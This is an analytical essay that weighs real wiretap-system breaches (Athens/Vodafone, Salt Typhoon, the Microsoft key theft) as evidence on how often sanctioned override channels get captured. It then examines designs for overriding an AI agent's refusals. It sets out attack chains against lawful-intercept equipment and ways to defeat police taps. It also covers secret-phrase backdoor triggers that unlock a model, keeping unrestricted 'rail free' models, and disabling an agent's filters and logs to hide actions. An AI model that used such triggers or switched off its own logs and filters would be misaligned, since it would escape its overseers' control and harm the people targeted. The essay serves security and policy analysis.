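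A complete wiretap system, with IMS as well as RES, would have raised the risk more. Someone with a stolen password could then have tapped the prime minister's phone with far less skill, though an auditor might have found the records of the tap.

The wiretap requirement may also have raised the risk in a way unrelated to RES, by discouraging carriers from encrypting calls. The intruders could copy calls inside the exchange because the calls crossed Vodafone's network unencrypted. Prevelakis and Spinellis note that end-to-end encryption makes lawful wiretaps very difficult. If carriers have left calls unencrypted partly to keep wiretapping possible, the demand for wiretaps did more harm than the RES software alone. But cost and compatibility could also explain the lack of encryption, so it's hard to say how much weight to give this effect.

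### Salt Typhoon without wiretap systems

If the carriers Salt Typhoon broke into had not had lawful intercept systems, the same break-in would still have given the hackers control of routers and accounts, and they could have stolen much of the same data.

| What the hackers took | What they could have taken without wiretap systems |
|---|---|
| Call records of more than a million users | Almost certainly the same records |
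| Calls and texts of about 150 people | Probably much the same, if they collected them through routers |
| A list of people under court-ordered surveillance | No such list from the carriers |

The entry for calls and texts is the least certain. If the hackers used the wiretap systems to collect them, the channel added much more harm than the table suggests. The hackers would also have gotten internet traffic from routers, although encryption would have made much of it unreadable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says that more than 90% of web traffic is encrypted.

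The target list is the best evidence that built-in access raised the risk. Even with full control of the routers, the hackers couldn't have obtained a list of the FBI's targets if the carriers hadn't held that information. Call records are a poor substitute. The hackers could have guessed some of the targets by looking for people whom FBI agents called often, but people under surveillance aren't usually on the phone to the FBI.

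The answer changes if carriers without wiretap systems would still have tapped phones by older methods. They would then have kept records like Pacific Bell's, and Salt Typhoon might have found some of them. In that case, the wiretap systems would have added risk only by replacing a few local databases with one list for the whole carrier.

Taking the lists away from the carriers would have left fewer places to steal them from, but they still would not have been safe, as the February 2026 breach of the FBI's own system showed.

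## Which safeguards would have stopped or exposed the breaches

Vodafone Greece kept its exchange logs for only five days, and at least one American carrier left a powerful management account without multifactor authentication. These are basic failures, so a better-run wiretap system might have withstood the same intruders. But premise 3 of the argument against override channels is that ordinary safeguards would not have been enough, because the weakness lies in the wiretap function itself. Landau similarly writes that adding wiretapping to a phone switch creates "an architected security breach".

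A breach counts against the premise if a known, affordable safeguard would have prevented it, and supports the premise if the only sure protection was to give up the wiretap function. Safeguards that only expose an intruder fall between these cases, because they help a carrier stop an illegal tap but not recover a stolen target list.

The answers are less certain for Salt Typhoon than for Athens, because nobody has publicly explained how the hackers got from the rest of the network into the wiretap systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation might have explained this, but President Trump disbanded the board and left the investigation unfinished, as Representative Doris Matsui complained at the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Global Networks at Risk* (2025) hearing.

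| Safeguard | Likely effect in Athens | Likely effect on Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an unused wiretap function | Much harder to tap the phones | None, because the carriers were using theirs |
| Leaving the function off by default | None, because it was already out of use | None on the stolen list; might have hindered new taps |
| Comparing authorised taps with active ones | Exposure, if the auditor studied a copy of the exchange's memory | None on the stolen list; might have exposed new taps |
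| Keeping logs on a separate machine | Probably a record of the installation | Perhaps earlier exposure, and a better record of the theft |
| Adversarial testing | Possible prevention, if Ericsson had then restricted patching | Possible prevention, if the tests covered the whole network |
| Isolating the management network | Possible prevention, unless the intruders had physical access | Probably the best chance of prevention |
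| Using fewer intermediaries | None known | None known |
| Requiring a person to activate each tap | None, because the rogue software bypassed the staff | None on the stolen list |

### Removing the function or switching it off

In his April 2025 testimony, which Muffett quotes, Blaze said wiretap capabilities should be off by default. He objected that carriers enable them even in facilities with no active wiretaps. His proposal would leave fewer switches where a hacker could start a tap with a few ordinary commands.

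An off switch would have done little in Athens, where Vodafone's wiretap function was already about as inactive as installed software can be. The intruders could rewrite the exchange's code while it was running, so they could have rewritten the switch too.

Some equipment may already work as Blaze wants. In *NSA able to compromise Cisco, Juniper, Huawei switches* (2013), the network engineer Roland Dobbins wrote that, as far as he knew, Cisco's intercept function does nothing until someone explicitly enables it. But a hacker who has stolen an administrator's account could presumably enable it too.

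Removing the software altogether is a stronger measure. Without RES, the Athens intruders would have had to write their own code for copying calls.

The main drawback is delay. According to the timeline in Prevelakis and Spinellis, Vodafone ordered wiretap software from Ericsson on 31 October 2005, and Ericsson delivered it 18 days later. That is far too slow for a kidnapping investigation. CALEA also requires American carriers to have the capability ready.

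On the other hand, American police managed for years without the function in most landline switches. In 2006 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported an FBI estimate that only 10 to 20 percent of these switches had their CALEA software activated, after the government had spent more than $450 million. The FBI had started with the places that mattered most to police. The landline estimate is weaker evidence about mobile phones, which account for most wiretaps, because the FBI estimated that the software was activated in about half of the older mobile switches and 90 percent of the newer ones.

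Neither measure would have protected the target lists at Verizon and AT&T, because both carriers had court-ordered taps running.

### Audits and logs

Comparing authorised with active taps should have been very easy at Vodafone. The company had no authorised taps, so any active tap was illegal.

The rogue software hid its taps from the exchange's own lists, so an auditor would have had to study a copy of the exchange's memory on another machine, as Ericsson's investigators eventually did. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend regular audits of this kind. They also recommend that the carrier use a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that rogue code in the exchange can't alter the results.

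Prevelakis and Spinellis also suggest a statistical check. Suppose the prime minister's phone is in use at 10:02, 11:40 and 15:15, and the same prepaid phone receives a call at each of those times. One match could be a coincidence, but dozens would be very suspicious. Marketing staff at phone companies already analyse call records in this way to study customers. Prevelakis and Spinellis conclude that Vodafone and Ericsson had all the information they needed to discover the intrusion long before the text messages failed.

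A separate log kept for longer than Vodafone's five days would probably have preserved a record of the installation. The six-space trick for disabling the log was part of the rogue software, so it probably couldn't have hidden the commands that first installed that software. But someone would still have had to read the log and notice something odd among thousands of routine commands.

At some American carriers, the hackers erased security logs. This would have been harder if the carriers had kept copies on a machine the hackers didn't control. Logs can expose this sort of breach even when they don't prevent it. The FBI found the February 2026 intrusion into its own surveillance system by following up abnormal log entries.

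Secrecy makes all such checks harder. Cisco's *Lawful Intercept Architecture*, a guide to the company's routers, explains that technicians cannot set up a tap from the router's ordinary command line and that error messages go to a separate device. This presumably helps keep technicians from learning whom the police are watching, but it also means the people who know the router best may be unable to spot an illegal tap. The carrier can appoint an auditor who sees everything, but that adds another person whom a spy could bribe for the target list.

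### Isolation, intermediaries and the human step

Isolating the wiretap systems would probably have been the most effective safeguard against Salt Typhoon. At two of the victims, the hackers explored other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA system. If the carriers had not connected the CALEA system to those parts, the hackers would have needed another way in. Landau recommends separating the software that controls taps from other applications as far as possible. She also recommends giving users hardware tokens, small devices that help prove who is logging in, and requiring two people to enable access.

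Nobody can isolate a wiretap system completely, because it has to send instructions to the switches and deliver the copied calls to the police. A carrier can keep these connections few and watch them closely, but a patient intruder may still get through one. T-Mobile says it stopped the same hackers before they could reach customers' calls or texts. If so, a large carrier can do much better than Verizon and AT&T did, although T-Mobile may have faced a less determined attempt.

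In Athens, isolation would have helped only if the intruders worked remotely, which is still unclear.

There is little evidence on whether using fewer intermediaries would have prevented the breaches. Schneier (2024), in *Entries Tagged "CALEA"*, inferred from the first news report that the hackers had attacked one of the companies that handle wiretap requests between the government and the carriers. Landau also thought this possible, but no investigator has publicly confirmed it. Fewer intermediaries might have helped the FBI more in 2026, when intruders got in through a vendor.

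CALEA already requires a carrier employee to activate each tap, but this step may have become a formality. Even a strict version would not have stopped the rogue software in Athens, because the software started taps without going through Vodafone's staff. It also would not have stopped anyone from reading a target list. Landau's two-person rule could help protect the list if an intruder who controls the computer can't impersonate both people.

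### What researchers found when they tested wiretap equipment

Adversarial testing means hiring experts to attack a system before real attackers do. There is decent evidence that regulators and manufacturers did too little of it.

Landau met FCC staff in 2011 and asked whether the commission's oversight of CALEA included threat modelling, which means systematically working out who might attack a system and how. She writes that for most of the meeting she couldn't make herself understood, but near the end the engineers and lawyers said, "Oh my God, we never thought about this."

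Later that year she spoke to Dickie George, who had been the NSA's technical director for information assurance. He told her that several large manufacturers had submitted CALEA-compliant switches for the testing required before the Defense Department could use them. The NSA found security problems in every switch it tested.

Both stories rest on Landau's own account. *Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin 2013) also reports the NSA result, but Bellovin often works with Landau and may have heard it from her. Neither gives the number of switches or the severity of the problems. It's also unclear how many of the problems were in the wiretap function, and experts would probably find faults in any complicated phone switch they examined. The NSA result is therefore only moderate evidence that wiretapping makes switches insecure, but better evidence that testing finds faults manufacturers have missed.

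#### Tom Cross and Cisco's routers

Cross, a researcher at IBM, came closest to showing how an outsider could take over a wiretap function. He reviewed the design that Cisco had published for tapping internet traffic and found six weaknesses, according to Route Fifty's *Lawful wiretap interfaces are vulnerable to unlawful exploits* (2010). He thought that none of them was probably serious alone, but that an attacker could combine them:

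1. The attacker guesses a username and password by trying many combinations, or forges a message that authorises a tap.
2. The router starts copying the target's traffic.
3. The attacker has the copy sent, unencrypted, to any address.
4. The system keeps no audit trail, so the carrier may never notice.

Thinkst's *Exploiting Lawful Intercept to Wiretap the Internet* (2010), an abstract of Cross's talk, adds that the attack relied partly on security flaws already public. It also says the talk would offer advice for carriers and propose changes to the design. Cisco said it had corrected the problems in its products. If those corrections worked, the weaknesses Cross found were mostly the result of bad engineering.

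Cross picked Cisco because it was the only company that had made its design public. He believed other companies' systems had similar flaws, according to OpenNet Initiative's *How Legal Wiretaps Could Let Hackers In* (2010), but he had no way to check. Even Cisco's design had appeared without a formal security review. The published version, *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004), opens with a note in which the internet standards body states that it did not base its decision to publish on such a review.

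#### Fooling a police wiretap

Blaze and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied whether suspects could defeat a tap on their own phones. In *Signaling vulnerabilities in wiretapping systems*, Sherr, Cronin and colleagues (2005) tested police equipment they had bought on the open market. Most of their work concerned an older kind of tap, in which a small device connects the suspect's line to a second line running to the police.

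When the suspect hangs up, this device plays a particular tone down the police line, and the recorder stops. The researchers found that a suspect could stop the recorder during a conversation by playing the same tone quietly, and the two people on the phone could still talk comfortably. Suspects could also disguise the numbers they dialled. A laptop needed between half an hour and two hours to learn which slightly distorted dialling tones the local phone switch would accept. It could then dial with tones that the switch understood but the police equipment often misread.

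Some newer CALEA systems recognised the same stop tone, according to manufacturers' literature. The FBI and the Justice Department had asked the FCC to make the tone a required feature. The FCC declined, but the tone became a common option. Police could fix the problem fairly simply by setting their recorders to ignore the tone and relying on the separate channel that carries call data.

Sherr, Shah and colleagues (2009), in *Can They Hear Me Now?*, then examined that separate channel. The technical standard that most carriers follow recommends a capacity of 64 kilobits per second, or 8,000 bytes. A completed internet phone call generates at least 1,293 bytes of messages when police are recording its content:

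8,000 ÷ 1,293 ≈ 6.2 calls per second

A suspect can fill the channel that carries wiretap messages to the police by having a computer place and drop calls quickly enough. The system then discards further messages without warning, including the ones that start the police recorder. Several taps can share a channel, so one suspect could also disrupt the surveillance of others.

The researchers confirmed that a home broadband connection could place calls fast enough. They also opened about 100 new data connections per second on Sprint's mobile network for four seconds, more than twice the 40 per second they estimated would fill the channel. They didn't test a real wiretap system, because police and manufacturers don't reveal their configurations. When the paper came out, Blaze wrote that he knew of no criminals using the technique (Blaze, in *Weaknesses in CALEA Wiretaps*).

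These two papers are about evading a tap, not taking one over. A suspect who silences a police recorder can't use it to listen to other people's calls. The papers matter here because the designers had apparently overlooked the most obvious adversary, a suspect who doesn't want the police to hear. Blaze concluded that the protocols had gone into use without any meaningful security analysis. Designers who did not plan for a suspect with a laptop are unlikely to have planned properly for a foreign intelligence service. The 2005 paper also describes a weakness more relevant to capture, that the standard required no special protection or authentication on the links between carriers and police.

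### Who pays for security

Landau, Bellovin and Blaze argued that carriers have little reason to pay for very secure wiretap software because their business doesn't depend on it, which helps explain this record. Vodafone, for example, chose to store billing records instead of older exchange logs. A carrier that loses its billing records loses money immediately, but if spies steal its list of wiretap targets, most of the harm falls on the FBI, and the carrier may never find out.

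Outsiders can't easily make up for this, since most manufacturers keep their designs secret. Cross's work suggests that openness helps, because he found flaws in the one public design and Cisco then fixed them.

But governments can change incentives. After the Salt Typhoon disclosures, Wyden urged the FCC to write rules that fully implement CALEA's security requirement, and urged the Justice Department to hold companies liable for security failures. Landau agrees that liability matters, but she puts more weight on testing the systems by attacking them, both before carriers install them and while they are in use, and on the government's power as a customer. The NSA's tests are a small example of this power, because manufacturers submitted to them to sell switches to the Defense Department. Blaze wants Congress to amend CALEA to require continuing security tests. He called something like Salt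 Typhoon "inevitable", according to The Washington Times, but he also said it would probably happen again unless the country made significant changes, so he doesn't seem to think the problem is hopeless.

Liability could backfire. Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that blaming the carrier encourages companies to hide incidents, and both Vodafone and Ericsson became less cooperative once the Greek authorities started accusing them. Prevelakis and Spinellis would prefer oversight closer to that of aviation, where national and international agencies monitor manufacturers and airlines closely without waiting for a crash. Testing also has limits. Bellovin, Blaze and Landau pointed out that even aircraft software, which is held to a very high standard, sometimes contains critical flaws.

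The history so far supports the incentive argument. In 1997 three civil liberties groups objected to implementing CALEA before the industry had settled its security procedures, but implementation went ahead anyway. In 2011 FCC staff told Landau that they hadn't thought about threat modelling. The FCC's 2025 ruling on network security lasted only ten months. Liability, mandatory standards and testing might well work, but nobody has seriously tried them on American wiretap systems.

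The two breaches give premise 3 only partial support. In Athens, the intruders were skilled enough that ordinary precautions might not have kept them out, especially if an insider helped them. But a carrier that regularly examined copies of its exchanges' memory could probably have caught them within weeks instead of months. In the American case, the hackers used known flaws and weakly protected accounts, so ordinary maintenance would have closed the routes they are publicly known to have used. A state agency with years to work might have found others, and any carrier that runs wiretaps holds a list of targets that could be stolen.

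The premise as stated is therefore too strong. The record better fits the weaker claim that useful safeguards existed, but the companies that could have installed them had little reason to pay for them. That claim would still be enough to make the case against an override channel if the channel's owner had equally little reason to protect it.

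## How far the known breaches can support an estimate of frequency

Premise 4 of the argument against override channels is that capture happens often enough to matter. The known breaches aren't enough to settle this, because the rate also depends on how many systems could have been breached. If three houses on a street burn down in ten years, the risk to each house depends on whether the street has ten houses or a thousand.

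Calculating how often wiretap systems are breached requires knowing how many systems there are and how many years each has been running. Nobody has published either figure.

### The missing count of wiretap systems

The best recent American figure is in the FCC's *CALEA Renewal Supporting Statement* (2025), which estimates that 3,000 carriers have to file plans describing how they secure their wiretap functions. The number of working intercept systems could be quite different. According to the FCC, a carrier can buy its compliance from an outside firm, so several small carriers may depend on one firm's equipment. The plans are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to count systems.

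Officials have long had trouble with this count. In 2006 the FCC told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that it did not know how many carriers there were. States license carriers, and their records were not always up to date. Carriers had to be able to tap phones but did not have to prove that they could. Verizon had carried out hundreds of wiretaps, while some other carriers said they had never received a request. A system that has never held a target list offers a spy much less to steal, so a year of its operation should count for less than a year of Verizon's.

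It's also unclear what to count. The five landline carriers that the inspectors interviewed had about 5,400 switches between them, so a rate per switch would be far lower than a rate per carrier. The Athens intruders put their software in four exchanges belonging to one company, which could count as one capture or four.

Two rough calculations show how much these choices matter. Both count Verizon and AT&T as the only American carriers whose wiretap systems intruders have captured.

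- Suppose 3,000 carriers have each run a system for 25 years. That makes 75,000 carrier-years, and two captures give a rate of about 0.003% a year.
- Suppose only the three largest mobile carriers matter, and each has run a system for 20 years. That makes 60 carrier-years, and two captures give a rate of about 3.3% a year.

The higher rate is more than a thousand times the lower one, and neither is a good estimate. The lower one includes many small carriers that a foreign intelligence service would probably ignore. The higher one is biased because it covers only the big carriers, a group we chose after learning that hackers got into two of them. And since one group hacked both in one campaign, it may be better to count the two breaches as one event.

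### Captures missing from the list

Some captures have probably never become public. The Athens intruders exposed themselves by accident, and the count of carriers that Salt Typhoon had hacked grew once companies knew how to search. Even a discovered capture can stay secret, as the intrusion into Google's surveillance database did for more than three years.

Carriers report compromised intercepts to the affected agencies but generally not to the public, so the FBI may have a much more complete list of breaches than anyone outside government.

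The public list also favours famous cases. The tapping of the Greek prime minister's phone is well known among people who study wiretapping, but a technician who listened to his neighbour's calls for a month might appear only in a local court record, if at all. A list compiled from news reports will therefore overrepresent foreign spies relative to employees who snoop.

Attackers also choose their targets, so a rate averaged over all carriers will be too high for a small rural carrier and too low for one that serves Washington. An override channel in military AI agents would be more like the Washington carrier, so the average would probably understate its risk.

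### From an annual rate to a ten-year risk

Suppose, despite all this, that somebody had a trustworthy annual capture rate *r*. The chance that a channel gets through one year without capture is 1 − *r*. If the rate stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it gets through *T* years is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance of at least one capture within *T* years is therefore:

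1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*

All the inputs in the following example are invented. Suppose researchers know of 3 captures in 400 carrier-years:

- The annual rate is 3 ÷ 400 = 0.75%. Over ten years, the chance of capture is 1 − 0.9925^10, or about 7%.
- If only one capture in four comes to light, there were really 12 captures. The annual rate is then 3%, and the ten-year chance is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

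So the answer nearly quadruples because of a number that nobody can observe directly.

Even if researchers knew of every capture, three would be very few from which to estimate a rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. The annual rate could then plausibly be anything from 0.15% to 2.2%, which gives a ten-year chance of between 1.5% and 20%.

Attackers' choice of targets can affect the estimate as much as the missing captures do. Suppose all three known captures happened at a few large carriers, which account for only 40 of the 400 carrier-years. The capture rate for those carriers would be 7.5% a year, giving each about a 54% chance of being captured at least once in ten years.

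### Several holders and a shared supplier

The risk grows quickly when several organisations hold the same kind of channel. If five independent holders each face a 3% chance of capture per year, the probability of at least one capture in ten years (50 holder-years) is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%.

But holders are rarely independent of one another. Cisco's *Lawful Intercept Service Bureaus and Mediation Device Suppliers* names only four firms that can run intercepts on a carrier's behalf, and recommends them to carriers that expect few requests. It also lists five preferred and six alternative makers of the equipment that passes intercepted traffic to the police. A flaw in one of these products, or a break-in at one of these firms, could affect many carriers at once.

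The table compares three arrangements of five holders over ten years, again with invented rates. It assumes that anyone who captures the supplier captures all its customers.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one holder is affected | Chance that all five are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent holders, 3% a year each | 78% | 0.1% |
| One shared supplier as the only way in, 3% a year | 26% | 26% |
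| 3% a year for each holder, plus 1% a year for a shared supplier | 80% | 10% |

If the supplier is the only way in, sharing one makes it less likely that any holder is captured but far more likely that all five are. The average number captured is the same as with independent holders, about 1.3 out of five. Which arrangement is better depends on whether capturing all five at once would do more than five times the harm of capturing one. It might for an override in AI agents, if an attacker could take control of every government agent at the same time.

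The supplier will probably be breached at a different rate from its customers. A specialist firm may have better security staff than a small carrier, but it is also a more attractive target.

### Signing keys that nobody is known to have stolen

Other organizations seem to keep very valuable secrets safe. Apple, for example, signs each iPhone update with a secret key, and phones check the signature before installing the update. Anyone who stole the key could make malicious software look like a genuine update. Companies typically keep such keys in a hardware security module, a device designed to sign data with a key without letting anyone copy the key.

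In 2018, the software engineer Ray Ozzie, formerly a senior figure at Microsoft, proposed a system called CLEAR. Each phone would store an encrypted copy of its passcode that only the manufacturer could decrypt. Police with a warrant would send this copy to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it with a key kept in a vault. Ozzie argued that companies could protect this key because they already protect their signing keys. Techdirt's *Software Legend Ray Ozzie Thinks He Can Safely Backdoor Encryption*, though very critical of the plan, accepts that companies like Apple do keep their signing keys secret.

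The lack of any publicly known theft of Apple's key is probably the best evidence against premise 4. The key would be very valuable to any intelligence service, so if the wiretap record were typical of all powerful secrets, we might have expected a known theft by now.

But a clean record has the same gaps as a list of breaches. Suppose 20 companies have each kept such a key for 15 years without a theft, which makes 300 key-years. Statisticians' rule of thumb is that when there are no events in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 1% a year, or nearly 10% over ten years. This estimate assumes the companies would have noticed a theft.

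Only some signing keys have no known breaches. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, writes in Cryptography Engineering's *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie’s “Clear” Proposal* (2018) that signing keys "leak all the time". Stuxnet's developers signed the malware, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, with valid keys that they had presumably stolen from software companies, and ordinary criminals later did the same. The estimated breach rate therefore depends on which cases are counted, and will be low if they are only the best-protected keys and high if they are only the biggest carriers.

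An attacker may not need to steal the key at all. The cryptographer Eran Tromer found a way round Ozzie's scheme as soon as he saw it presented. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, explains how it works:

1. A criminal steals a victim's phone and copies the code that it displays for the police.
2. He lets the police seize a different device, which displays the victim's code as its own.
3. The police get a warrant for the seized device, and the manufacturer decrypts the passcode.
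4. The police type the passcode into the seized device, which sends it to the criminal.

A criminal can gain access to a victim's phone by deceiving whoever controls the key, even if the key never leaves the vault. This is capture by deception, like a fake emergency data request, and a record of key thefts would miss it.

### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US government inquiry.

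When a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, a digital pass signed with one of its keys. The mail service checks the signature and lets the user in. The hackers had the key, so they could make their own passes. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The key should not have worked. Microsoft created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but the company replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government mailboxes.

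The State Department discovered the breach, which Microsoft had not noticed, because its staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. By then the hackers had been reading mailboxes for about a month, possibly longer.

Nobody knows how or when the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It later admitted that it had not found a crash file containing the key. The theft could have happened at any time between 2016 and May 2023. It belongs on the list of captures, but we can't assign it to a year or say how long the hackers held the key before using it.

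The Microsoft case weakens the argument from signing keys less than it first seems to. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable, said Microsoft had not protected the key well enough, and found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. It recommended isolated storage, with dedicated hardware where feasible. The case is good evidence that a rich and expert company can leave a very valuable key poorly protected for years, but it provides no evidence that a well-run hardware module failed.

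Google linked at least one entity tied to the Microsoft hackers to the group that breached Google and exposed its surveillance database. The review board also reports that the industry has connected the hackers to a 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. RSA's customers used those keys to generate login codes. If one group was responsible for all three breaches, they are not independent. The risk to a channel may depend less on an average rate of breaches than on whether a few very capable groups decide to target it.

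### Which record applies to an override channel

Critics of Ozzie's plan argued that a key for unlocking phones would be much harder to protect than a key for signing updates. Their reasons help in deciding which track record to apply to an AI override.

A company might use its key for signing updates once a month. *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018) estimates that an unlocking key would be used several times a day, and thousands of times a year, on behalf of some 15,000 American police agencies. If each use carried a one in 100,000 chance of leaking the key (an invented figure), the annual risk would be about 0.01% with twelve uses a year and about 9.5% with 10,000.

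This can't be the whole explanation, because an idle key can also be stolen, and some keys seem to stay secure despite heavy use. Errata Security (2018) points to Let's Encrypt, a service that vouches for the identity of websites and has signed hundreds of thousands of certificates with a key locked in a vault. But the post adds that attackers can fool the service into certifying a site they don't own. Frequent use may therefore put the approval process at more risk than the key.

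More requests usually mean more staff with access, and each could make a mistake or take a bribe. The computer scientist Stefan Savage, who has his own plan for unlocking phones, replies that a company could require several people to act together and could record each use. According to Monteiro, Mayank Varia suggests handling requests in batches, as rarely as software updates. Both ideas would make an unlocking key more like a signing key, but batching would make the key useless in an emergency.

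Specter (2016), writing for a group of security researchers in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault, Exceptional Access, and False Equivalences*, accepts that companies can store valuable keys safely but argues that it is hard to let somebody use them repeatedly. When Apple built a backup system for customers' passwords, it destroyed the keys that could have let its own staff in. Apple's success is evidence that a company can lock everyone out, which is easier than letting only the right people in.

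**Value to states.** A post from the Cato Institute argues that security is adequate only if breaking it costs more than the attacker would gain. Malicious software signed with a stolen key must run on someone's device, where an expert may find it, and the company can then cancel the key. Someone who decrypts stolen data leaves no such evidence and can do it again. A key that an attacker can use repeatedly in secret is worth more, so it needs better protection.

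An AI override would resemble an update-signing key if a developer used it twice a year and several people had to approve each use. If thousands of police officers used it for everyday warrants, it would resemble a wiretap system, and its owner should expect it to be captured more often. Either kind of override would be very valuable to a foreign state, so the low rate at which obscure rural carriers' wiretap systems are captured would be a poor guide to its risk.

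### What premise 4 can bear

The known cases show that states and criminals can capture sanctioned access channels, including ones run by large and competent companies. A capture can also go unnoticed for months. The one in Athens went unnoticed for seven months, and investigators estimate that Salt Typhoon had access to one carrier's wiretap system for about 18. But the cases don't yield a precise annual rate, and any such rate for AI override channels would rest mostly on the assumptions of the person quoting it.

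To decide whether a channel is worth having, its owner may only need to know whether the annual rate of capture is below a threshold. If one capture would do as much harm as 200 years of ordinary use would do good, that threshold is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The plausible range in the invented example, from 0.15% to 2.2%, includes rates above and below it. If a capture could help somebody seize a government, the harm might equal thousands of years of benefit, and the owner would have to show a rate far lower than any public record could establish.

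## Forms an override channel in an AI agent could take

How easily an attacker could capture an override channel depends on how its owner builds it. The owner could train the agent to obey an authenticated message, train it to respond to a secret phrase, keep a second model without the constraint, add a switch to the software around the model, or give certain accounts extra permissions. The closest public examples come from research on access control and the rules AI companies publish for their models.

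Suppose a judge authorises detectives to enter a suspect's laptop remotely and copy his messages within ten days. They ask an AI agent to do it, but the agent refuses to break into computers even when they show it the warrant, perhaps because it can't tell a real warrant from a forged one, so they resort to an override.

### An authenticated instruction

In this design the developer trains the agent to go ahead when an order comes from a particular source, such as a court. A language model can't reliably verify the source alone, because it receives only text and anyone can type "this is the court". Ordinary software would therefore check it. The court would sign the order with a secret digital key, and a server would verify the signature and pass the order to the agent in a part of the conversation that users can't write to.

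AI companies already have that last piece. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, gives every message a role, such as system, developer or user (OpenAI, 2025). The application sets the role from outside, and the role determines how much authority the message has. A user who types that he works for OpenAI still has only a user's authority.

The court's order could name the suspect's laptop and expire after ten days, so a thief who copied it could do little with it. Stealing the court's signing key would be far worse, because the thief could sign orders for any computer, and every agent that relied on the key would obey them. The court could cancel the key, and if one server does all the checking, only that server would need to be updated. But an intruder who controlled that server could skip the check.

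Who holds the key also matters. Tara Lenich, the Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures on wiretap orders, could not have forged a digital signature if the court alone had held the key. If her own office had held it, her forgeries would have been more convincing. Even a court with sole control of the key might sign an order because a detective lied in the application.

### A secret key trained into the model

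Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an early research example, *SudoLM*, so that one model could answer medical questions for qualified users and refuse them for everyone else. The key is a string of ten random tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Training on restricted questions makes the model favour a detailed answer when the key is present and a refusal when it is absent. Liu and colleagues describe the key as a backdoor trigger put to good use.

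The researchers tested the method on three of Meta's fairly small Llama models. On medical questions, the models correctly answered or refused at least 99.7% of the time. On a second test, about invented authors, they scored between about 95% and 98%. A model that answered everything would have scored about 91% on that test, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The published precision and recall imply that the three models answered roughly 5, 43 and 69 of the 400 restricted questions that came without the key. A lock like this may therefore let some people through even if nobody steals the key.

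Guessing the key seems hopeless by comparison. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^10, or about 10^45, possible keys of that length. Liu and colleagues tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. (This sits a little oddly with the answers they gave when there was no key at all.)

SudoLM controls what a model will tell people, but the same training could presumably unlock actions, which are what the police need from an agent. A detective would put the phrase before his request, and the agent would access the laptop.

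If the override is a secret phrase, it isn't tied to a particular laptop, warrant or detective. A detective who used it under a warrant could use it the next day on his ex-wife's computer, and anyone who had seen it on his screen could use it too. Every override request also includes the phrase, so a system that stores requests for auditing stores the phrase as well. The log might show that somebody used the override, but if fifty officers share the phrase, only a separate record of logins could identify which officer it was.

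Liu and colleagues warn that a leaked key could give someone unauthorised control of the model. They also list the fixed key as a limitation where credentials need frequent updates. Changing it would mean retraining the model, and copies already in use elsewhere would still respond to the old phrase. They suggest that later versions could have several keys for different groups of users, which would make a leak easier to trace but create more keys to steal.

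### A separate model without the constraint

The developer could instead make a second version of the agent that never learned to refuse, or that had refusal trained out of it. For anyone who can use the second version, this has the same effect as suspending refusal in the law-following agent, even though that agent is unchanged.

Developers have ordinary reasons to keep a model that can output restricted content. OpenAI calls such models "rail free" and writes that they can be very useful for safety testing and red teaming (adversarial testing). It adds that the models it deploys publicly should follow the Model Spec. OpenAI doesn't say in the comment whether it keeps rail-free models or who could use them.

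If the second version runs on the developer's servers, the police use it through an account, and the developer can log what they do and cut them off. If the police run it on their own computers, anyone who copies the model file gets the same privilege wherever they have enough computing power, and nobody can revoke that access. The only record of use may be the one the police choose to keep.

The agent would enter the suspect's laptop as asked. It would also enter the wrong laptop if a detective mistyped the address, or a journalist's laptop if a minister wanted it to. Unlike with a key or a signed order, the agent would never go back to refusing afterwards.

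Liu and colleagues had a more practical reason for deciding against separate versions, since each one takes extra work to train and maintain. A regulator might see an advantage in them, because it can inspect a separate model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares law-following agents to regulated British investment funds and suggests that a material change to an agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, should require a change to its authorisation. A police version would then need its own approval. The regulator could miss a secret key that was in the model from the start unless it knew to ask about one.

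### A setting outside the model

Developers can surround an agent with other software, such as a filter that blocks certain requests and a log that records what the agent does. An administrator could turn these off for one customer or one task. This privilege belongs to the administrator's account, so a thief who takes over the account gains control of whatever systems it manages. Once somebody notices the theft, the owner can easily revoke the thief's access by changing the password, and then restore the setting.

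If a filter was blocking the agent from connecting to other people's computers, turning it off might be enough to help the detectives. If the refusal comes from the model's training, the agent will still refuse. In either case, turning off the log would not get the detectives into the laptop and would only hide what they did there, as the intruders at Vodafone Greece hid their commands by disabling the exchange's log.

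A police force might ask for an override channel that keeps no log, because a log would name its suspects. Encrypting the log and giving the key to a court would be safer than having no log.

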